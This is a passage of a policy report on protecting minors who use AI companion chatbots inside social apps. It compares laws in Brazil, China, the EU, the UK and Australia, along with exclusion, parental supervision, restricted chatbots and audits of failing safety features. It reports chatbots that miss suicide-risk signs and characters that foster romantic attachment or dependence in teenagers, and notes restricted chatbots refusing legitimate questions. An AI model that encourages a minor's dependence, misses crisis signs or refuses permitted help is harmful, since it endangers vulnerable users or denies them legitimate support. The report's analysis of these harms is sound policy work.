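In 2026 eSafety made chatbots one of its first priorities under the codes, and it had reason to. It said that two companion services it had questioned, Nomi and Chub AI, reported having no dedicated safety staff or moderators. The codes set rules for what these services produce, but a company with no moderators has few ways to find out when its chatbot breaks them.

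### Brazil

Brazil's digital statute for children and adolescents, Law 15.211 of 2025, has applied since March 2026. It covers digital products and services that are aimed at minors or that minors are likely to use, which is broad enough to include a chatbot on a social platform. Social networks must link the accounts of users up to the age of 16 to a parent's or guardian's account. Platforms must also offer parental controls. They may not profile minors for advertising or rely on a stated birthday to keep minors away from unsuitable material.

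Brazil's statute regulates access and supervision more than conversation. A parent with a linked account can switch off the chatbot only if the platform's parental controls include it. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, enforces the law. Fines can reach 10 percent of a company's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais (about US$9 million) per violation.

### China

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules specifically for AI services that imitate human personality and interact emotionally with users. Providers would need a guardian's explicit consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. They would also have to offer a minors' mode with time limits, and let guardians receive safety alerts, block particular characters and prevent spending. A provider that suspected a user was a minor would have to switch the user to that mode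 and allow an appeal. All users would get a reminder to pause after two hours of continuous use.

The final measures, issued in April 2026 and in force since July, appear to go further by barring virtual partners and virtual relatives for minors. This would be similar to the New Mexico court's ban on romantic chatbots, but would apply nationwide.

China's approach suits embedded chatbots because its rules apply based on how a chatbot behaves, not where people find it. It also requires providers to monitor users for signs of their age and emotional state. The same regulator controls political speech online, so this monitoring carries risks that a parent's consent does not remove.

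### One 14-year-old in five jurisdictions

Suppose a 14-year-old opens a chat with an AI character in the inbox of a large social app. Another user made the character, it presents itself as a friend, and the platform has her correct age.

| Place | Is access allowed? | What must the platform do? | Who enforces the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes, unless national law sets a higher minimum age | Protect her under Article 28, and make clear that the character is an AI. The guidelines add that it should not promote the character and should let her opt out | The Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for most others, and separate authorities for the AI Act |
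| UK | Yes, until the under-16 ban takes effect | Assess the risks to children and protect her from pornography and content that encourages self-harm, suicide or eating disorders | Ofcom |
| Australia | No, if the app is one that the minimum age covers | Take reasonable steps to stop her having an account | eSafety |
| Brazil | Yes, with her account linked to a parent's | Link the accounts and offer parental controls | The ANPD |
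| China | With a guardian's consent, under the December 2025 draft | Provide a minors' mode, time limits and guardian controls | The Cyberspace Administration of China |

If the KIDS Act passed as proposed, EU law would no longer allow the child to have an ordinary account. She could have only a limited account through a parent, and any chatbot she could use there could not simulate a relationship likely to make her dependent.

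Now suppose the character says it is in love with her but never becomes explicit. The final Chinese measures appear to prohibit this. The EU guidelines contain only a general safety standard, and the Australian codes and the UK's content duties probably don't cover it. Brazil's statute imposes general duties to protect minors, which the ANPD could try to apply here. Outside China, the clearest prohibition would come from the platform's own rules, which the platform can change.

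If the 14-year-old registered as 20, her protection depends partly on whether the platform must look beyond her stated age. The EU guidelines and Brazil's statute do not accept a stated birthday as sufficient proof of age, at least for features that only adults should have. Australia requires platforms to take reasonable steps to find underage accounts, and China's draft would require the provider to act on signs that she is a minor. In the UK, the strictest age checks apply to the most harmful content, such as pornography, so a platform that bans such content may have no duty to discover her real age before the character starts talking to her.

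## Should minors be excluded, supervised by their parents or given a restricted chatbot?

A platform can bar minors from a chatbot, let them use it under a parent's supervision, or give them a more limited version. Meta does all three, barring teenagers from AI characters, giving them a restricted Meta AI, and offering their parents tools to supervise its use. People mostly disagree about which chatbots to close to teenagers and how much to rely on parents for the rest.

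### Exclusion

To exclude minors, a platform has to identify them and close the chat. It doesn't have to judge each answer the chatbot might give.

In late 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters. By then it faced several lawsuits, including one from Megan Garcia over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III. The American Bazaar reported that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over suicides and mental health crises. By settling, the parties avoided a trial over whether the chatbots had contributed to the harm.

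Meta withdrew its characters from teenagers in two steps. By October 2025 it had limited teenagers to a small group of characters on subjects such as education, sports and hobbies. On 23 January 2026 Meta announced that it would block teenagers from those too, in every country, within weeks. The block covers anyone who gave a teenage birthday and anyone Meta suspects of being a teenager. Meta called it a temporary pause while it built a new version with parental controls from the start.

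Meta also had legal reasons to act. Engadget's *Meta is temporarily pulling teens' access from its AI chatbot characters* (2026) pointed out that the FTC and the Texas attorney general were investigating and that the New Mexico trial was about to begin. In mid-2026 the characters were still closed to under-18s, and Meta AI was the only chatbot Meta let them use on its platforms.

#### The case for and against

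Common Sense Media recommends that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In support, it can cite the safety tests, in which chatbots often missed signs of suicide risk even when told that the user was a teenager. A better filter would reduce such failures, but closing the chat to minors would prevent them altogether. Supporters of exclusion who think a few deaths are reason enough also don't need to show that companions harm the average teenager.

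The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, opposes bans. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are copying failed social media policies, and that bans cut children off from a technology's benefits without addressing its particular risks. She accepts that child suicides and other recent events show a need for regulation, including rules for conversations about suicide, but she opposes age checks for all users, content restrictions and legal time limits.

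Ambrose wants phones and other devices to offer a "child flag" that parents can turn on. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content for the child. Parents would set it once per device, and chatbot companies wouldn't have to collect more personal data. But the flag is optional, and if parents never turned it on, every app that relied on it would treat the child as an adult.

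ConnectSafely's *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters* makes a related argument against confusing how severe a harm is with how common it is. The online safety group believes that most young people have positive experiences with chatbots, so one rule for everyone is a mistake. This is a good argument against treating every teenage user as a patient, but a weaker one against closing one kind of product, because even rare deaths can outweigh the common benefit of an entertaining chat.

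#### Where teenagers go next

The benefit of excluding teenagers depends on what they do instead. When Meta announced the pause, it did not say how many teenagers were using the characters, so its announcement does not show how many conversations the pause ended. Experience elsewhere suggests that some teenagers would look for a substitute. Most users of the Korean role-play app Zeta are teenagers, and Australian teenagers have got around their country's social media ban fairly easily.

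A teenager who loses access to one chatbot won't always switch to a worse one. In the Singaporean tests of how chatbots respond to users in a suicidal crisis, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 produced far fewer harmful replies than Character.AI's characters. A 15-year-old who took her problems to one of those assistants instead of a character might be safer, but she would gain little by moving to Replika or Grok. Researchers could study this by surveying the same teenagers before and after a platform closes its characters, and comparing them with teenagers who use a chatbot that stays open.

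#### Who loses

Excluding minors does not protect teenagers whom the platform wrongly classes as adults, because they still get the adult chatbot. It also does not stop other users from making a character based on a real child. A teenager who leaves for an app with weaker safeguards may be worse off than before.

Excluding minors is a loss for teenagers who use characters well, as some of the Reddit users in the Drexel study did. The January pause also closed the characters about sports and hobbies, which are the hardest to object to. A teenager who has become attached to a character may find a sudden closure distressing, as adult users of Replika did when it changed. A platform could reduce this distress by announcing the date in advance, letting users save their chats, and suggesting people they could talk to.

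### Supervision by parents

Supervision gives parents information about their teenager's chatbot use and some control over it. This is useful because families want different things, and a parent may know that a child is fragile when the platform doesn't. But supervision protects only teenagers whose parents sign up, and those parents can act only on what the tools show them.

#### Meta's tools

In October 2025 Meta announced that parents would be able to block individual AI characters or switch off one-on-one chats with all of them. Meta AI would stay available either way. Before releasing these controls, Meta removed teenagers' access to the characters. Parents can still limit a teenager's total time in the app, including time with the chatbot, to as little as 15 minutes a day.

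Meta added topic summaries for parents in April 2026, starting in the US, the UK, Australia, Canada and Brazil. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI* (2026), parents can see what their teenager has asked Meta AI about in the app over the past week, including questions it declined to answer, but not the messages or the replies. The teenager can see the same list.

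The labels are very broad. Meta sorts conversations into 16 topics, and "Relationships" covers friendships, couples, families, self-identity and "interactions with AI". A parent who sees that label can't tell whether their son asked how to cheer up a friend or told the chatbot he loved it. Tapping the label shows everything the topic could include, not what the teenager raised. Very short messages may produce no topic.

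The summary's vague labels help protect teenagers' privacy. A girl who asks whether she might be gay would appear under the same label as one who asks about an argument with her sister, so the summary wouldn't out her to her parents. More detailed labels would tell parents more but would also discourage some teenagers from asking.

In July 2026, Meta added self-harm alerts for supervising parents in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, with a worldwide release planned by the end of the year (Meta, 2026). A clear reference to self-harm can trigger an alert even if it is subtle. Meta already alerted parents when teenagers repeatedly searched Instagram for self-harm terms within a short time.

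Meta extended supervision to its standalone Meta AI app on 5 October 2026, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026). Parents see the same weekly summary of topics, but not the conversations, and can choose the stricter Limited Content setting. The release is global, according to MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026). It closes a gap, because the April summaries covered each app separately and did not include this one. Meta's supervision still doesn't cover teenagers' use of other companies' chatbots.

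#### How many parents enrol

Few families use parental supervision tools, judging by the few published figures. By the end of 2022, fewer than 10 percent of teenagers on Instagram had supervision turned on, according to a *Washington Post* report described by Social Media Today. In early 2024, Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told US senators that about 200,000 parents were linked to 400,000 teenagers' accounts through the company's parental tool. Snapchat had 60 million daily users under 18, according to The Hill, so the tool covered about one in 150.

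These figures are old, and enrolment has grown. Meta reported in April 2026 that the number of supervised teenagers in the US had more than doubled since the previous year, but did not say how many there were. Doubling from 2 percent would still leave about 96 percent of teenagers unsupervised, and doubling from 10 percent would leave about 80 percent. SBS reported that at the states' trial in August 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, could not recall whether Meta had ever disclosed the share of teenage accounts with parental controls turned on.

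Parents say they use parental controls more than the platform figures suggest. In a survey by the Family Online Safety Institute and the polling company Ipsos, 47 percent of parents said they fully used the controls available to them, Fortune (2025) reported. The survey covered seven kinds of control, including web filters and spending limits, so a parent could be among the 47 percent without ever opening Instagram's supervision tools.

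Even an excellent alert system reaches only parents who have enrolled in supervision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 teenagers tell Meta AI about self-harm in a month, 10 percent of them have a supervising parent, and the software detects 90 percent of cases. Meta would alert the parents of 900 teenagers. Perfect detection would raise that to 1,000, while doubling enrolment instead would raise it to 1,800. Teenagers whose parents aren't alerted depend on how the chatbot responds.

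Researchers at the London School of Economics and the children's rights group 5Rights found that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from protective defaults and towards tools such as parental controls (LSE, *New report signals more work needed in child online safety*, 2026). This shifts the work of protecting children from companies to families, and the children most at risk may be in the families least able to do it.

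#### What parents can see

Even parents who supervise closely may miss the most common uses of a chatbot. In *What Parents Can See*, Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) compared how parents and teenagers write about young people's AI companions on Reddit. They began with 3.2 million posts from January 2023 to July 2026, drawn from six parenting forums and two teenage ones. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 1,628 relevant posts. Another model then labelled the uses, risks and benefits in each post, using definitions the researchers had developed and tested by hand.

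| What the post describes | Teenage forums (1,489 posts) | Parenting forums (139 posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Use for emotional support or advice | 31% | 19% |
| Use for romantic or sexual interaction | 25% | 36% |
| Sexual or age-inappropriate content as a risk | 6% | 47% |
| Attachment and dependence as a risk | 19% | 16% |
| Emotional support as a benefit | 27% | 5% |

Berkane and colleagues think parents report what they can notice from outside the conversation. A child who chats until 2 a.m. looks tired the next day, and a parent who checks the chat history will notice sexual messages. But a teenager who complains to a chatbot about an argument at school shows no such signs, and the chat looks ordinary. Parents most often described restricting use (39 percent of posts) or monitoring it (37 percent). Only 3 percent described using the chatbot with their child.

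The difference over sexual content is too large to put down to chance, but it has other possible explanations. Parents have more reason to ask a forum for help when they find explicit messages than when a chatbot gives their daughter sensible advice. Some parents may also know about the emotional support and not consider it a benefit. The two groups come from different families, so the study can't show what any parent missed about their own child. The sample of parents' posts is also small, and 5 percent of it is only about seven posts.

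If the researchers are right, Meta's topic summaries help a little, because they alert parents to conversations they would otherwise not know about. A parent who sees the topic "Health and Well-being" still has to ask the teenager what was discussed. Meta offers sample questions, such as whether the teenager has ever asked AI something because it felt easier than asking a person. Talks between parents and children about AI are uncommon. Berkane and colleagues cite research in which only about a fifth of parents had discussed appropriate AI use with their child in the previous six months.

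#### Who loses

Supervision does nothing for teenagers whose parents are absent, overworked or unfamiliar with the tools. It can also harm a teenager who has reason to fear a parent. If she tells Meta AI that she is hurting herself because of what happens at home, her message may trigger an alert to the person responsible. Meta's human reviewers could withhold the alert when a chat suggests abuse and direct her to a child protection service instead, but they would have to judge from a few messages.

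Supervision also has drawbacks for teenagers who value privacy, even in safe homes. *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (Yu, Cao et al., 2025) cites research in which 76 percent of children's reviews of parental control apps gave one star, and children reported damage to their relationship with their parents. People with complaints write more reviews, but resentment still matters because a teenager who feels watched can switch to a chatbot her parents don't know about.

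### A restricted chatbot

A restricted chatbot answers minors differently from adults and often gives them fewer features. Meta AI and Snapchat's My AI adjust their answers for teenagers. OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for teens in August 2026, and its parental controls combine restriction with supervision.

A restricted chatbot protects every teenager the platform identifies, whether or not a parent takes part, and still lets them get help with homework and everyday worries. But it relies on the company to get the chatbot's answers right. In the SAFE-Teen tests, giving chatbots instructions for teenage users made all of them safer, though many failures remained.

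#### Where parents and experts draw the line

Adults don't agree on what a restricted chatbot should allow. Yu and colleagues showed real conversations between young people and Character.AI characters to eight parents and 13 people with a background in developmental psychology. The conversations came from 11 users aged 13 to 21 who had donated 253 chat logs. Each participant usually read four excerpts, said what seemed good or worrying, and explained what the company should do about it.

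Parents tended to call a conversation high risk after a single event, such as a mention of suicide or a flirtatious line, while the experts looked for patterns, such as repeated references to self-harm or lasting dependence. Both groups also considered the young person's maturity, the character's age, and whether the user or the chatbot was steering the conversation. Both saw value in age-appropriate practice for real relationships.

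Experts and parents disagreed most about when to involve a parent. The experts wanted the company to contact someone only in a crisis, and to build other safeguards for the young person. Parents also wanted to hear about sex, drugs, bullying and disturbing characters, with a summary and advice on how to raise the subject. Meta's alerts cover only suicide and self-harm, which is close to what the experts wanted, but one ambiguous remark can trigger them, which is closer to what parents wanted.

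Participants preferred that a chatbot stop a risky role-play gradually rather than refuse abruptly. It could slow the role-play, ask the teenager to reflect on it, and explain why it was changing course. Participants also suggested ratings like those for films and games, and cards listing each character's age, values and likely behaviour.

Some parents worried about characters that promoted values at odds with the family's beliefs on sexual identity or politics. Letting parents adjust answers to fit those beliefs would please them, but a gay teenager in such a family could lose one of the few safe places to ask questions. It would be better to let parents tighten limits on explicit material while keeping factual answers about identity and health the same for everyone.

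The study was too small to estimate how common these views are among American parents. The use of short excerpts may also have affected the result, because excerpts show events better than patterns, although participants could open the full logs. Teenagers supplied the conversations but were not interviewed about where to draw the line.

#### Who loses

A restricted chatbot can still harm teenagers in ways its restrictions miss. Gradual attachment is the hardest case, because every reply can be suitable for a 13-year-old while the habit makes her lose sleep and friends. The restrictions can also block legitimate questions. For example, the chatbot may refuse to discuss food with a 17-year-old recovering from an eating disorder, and Meta's Limited Content setting makes refusals more likely.

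### Do the platforms' safety features work?

Supervision and restriction both require platforms to build features that work. In June 2026 the Cybersafety Research Center, run by New York University and Northeastern University, published an audit of 86 youth safety features on Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. The researchers called it the first independent audit of the four platforms' advertised child safety tools, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online?* reported that the tests ran from December 2025 to June 2026 with support from the nonprofit Heat Initiative.

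Researchers tested 86 social media child safety features and only 35 passed, according to Duffy's CNN report *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*. They created accounts with children's birthdays, and adult accounts aged 25 or over to test the limits on contact with children. They checked whether a young person would come across each feature in normal use, whether a teenager could get around it, and whether an adult could get past the messaging restrictions. A feature passed only if it worked as the company described and a child could realistically find and use it.

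| Platform | Features tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |

Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 34 of the 51 failed features were broken or trivially easy to get around, nine never appeared when the researchers tried to trigger them, and eight worked but were hard to find. So 43 features, exactly half of those tested, did not work or never appeared.

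In one serious failure, TikTok suggested "how to pretend to eat your food" after an account registered to a minor searched for eating disorders and self-harm. In another, an adult Snapchat account could find and message a child's account, and the child saw those messages after accepting the friend request. Every feature meant to prevent bullying failed, as did two-thirds of those meant to limit compulsive use.

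The companies disputed much of this. Meta called the report "fundamentally flawed" and argued that some warnings may not have appeared because nothing had triggered them. Instagram said its prompt to reconsider a cruel comment isn't designed to appear when the two users follow each other. TikTok said its own review found its features working as intended. Snapchat said many of the findings came from deliberately bypassing protections in ways that typical users don't.

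Meta's point about the missing features is fair, but even if all nine are excluded, 34 of the 86 would still be broken. Snapchat's objection is weaker, because teenagers who want to get around a limit will try to. In other cases the two sides disagree about what a feature should do. Instagram stops adults from starting conversations with teenagers who don't follow them, but if the teenager writes first, the adult can reply without restriction. Meta says the feature should work this way because the teenager wanted contact, but it doesn't protect a 13-year-old whom an adult has persuaded to write first.

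An earlier test of Instagram's teenage accounts gave a similar result. Fairplay (2025), a children's advocacy group, reported that 64 percent of the tools tested were ineffective and 17 percent worked as Meta described. Academics from the same two universities took part, so the confirmation is not fully independent.

The published examples concern search, comments, messages and time limits rather than chatbots. But many of the failed features relied on lists of blocked terms that a misspelling could defeat, and a chatbot that relied on the same kind of list would have the same problem.

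The researchers didn't test parental controls. Duffy reports that teenagers could "snooze" reminders to take a break on three of the platforms, but Meta and YouTube said that teenagers couldn't dismiss limits set by a parent. Supervision may therefore make some features harder to dismiss, but only for the minority of teenagers who are supervised.

Two of the successes gave users little choice. Instagram makes teenagers' accounts private automatically. TikTok gives children who sign up as under 13 a version without search or messaging, and they can't sign up again on the same device with an earlier birth date. Laura Edelson, who led the research, told Northeastern University that for the youngest users, removing a risky service works better than building "a fence or a guardrail around it". That supports excluding young children from AI characters but leaves open what to do about 16-year-olds.

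### How the three answers treat different teenagers

The table shows what would happen to six teenagers if a platform used each of the three approaches alone, assuming that supervised teenagers get the ordinary chatbot.

| Teenager | Exclusion | Supervision | Restricted chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| The platform thinks she is an adult | She gets the adult chatbot | She gets the adult chatbot, and her parents get no alerts | She gets the adult chatbot |
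| Her parents never set up supervision | She has the same protection as other teenagers | She has no extra protection | She has the same protection as other teenagers |
| She vents about a fight with a friend | She has to find someone or something else | She can continue, and a parent may see a broad topic | She can continue, if the chatbot doesn't refuse |
| She is in crisis and afraid of her father | She has to find help elsewhere | An alert may go to him | She should get a crisis line |
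| She spends hours every night with one character | She can't do this on the platform | A parent may notice the hours | Every reply may pass the filters while the habit grows |
| She wants a romantic character | She may look for another app | Her parents can decide | The chatbot refuses, and she may look for another app |

None of the approaches helps the first teenager, who depends on whatever prohibitions apply to every user. For the others, a combination covers more than any single approach. A restricted assistant can protect teenagers whose parents aren't involved, and closing romantic characters to minors removes the product that is hardest to design restrictions for. Parents who are able to supervise can then add their own attention.

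Combining these approaches also combines their drawbacks. A supervised teenager with a restricted assistant and no access to characters has less privacy, gets more refusals and has fewer places to practise a conversation than an adult using the same app. These limits may be reasonable for a 13-year-old but excessive for a 17-year-old. A platform could open more subjects and send parents less information as a teenager gets older, while keeping the crisis safeguards the same. To do this, it would need to know more than whether a user is under 18, but the Meta consent judgment requires Meta only to sort teenagers into a single group aged 13 to 17.
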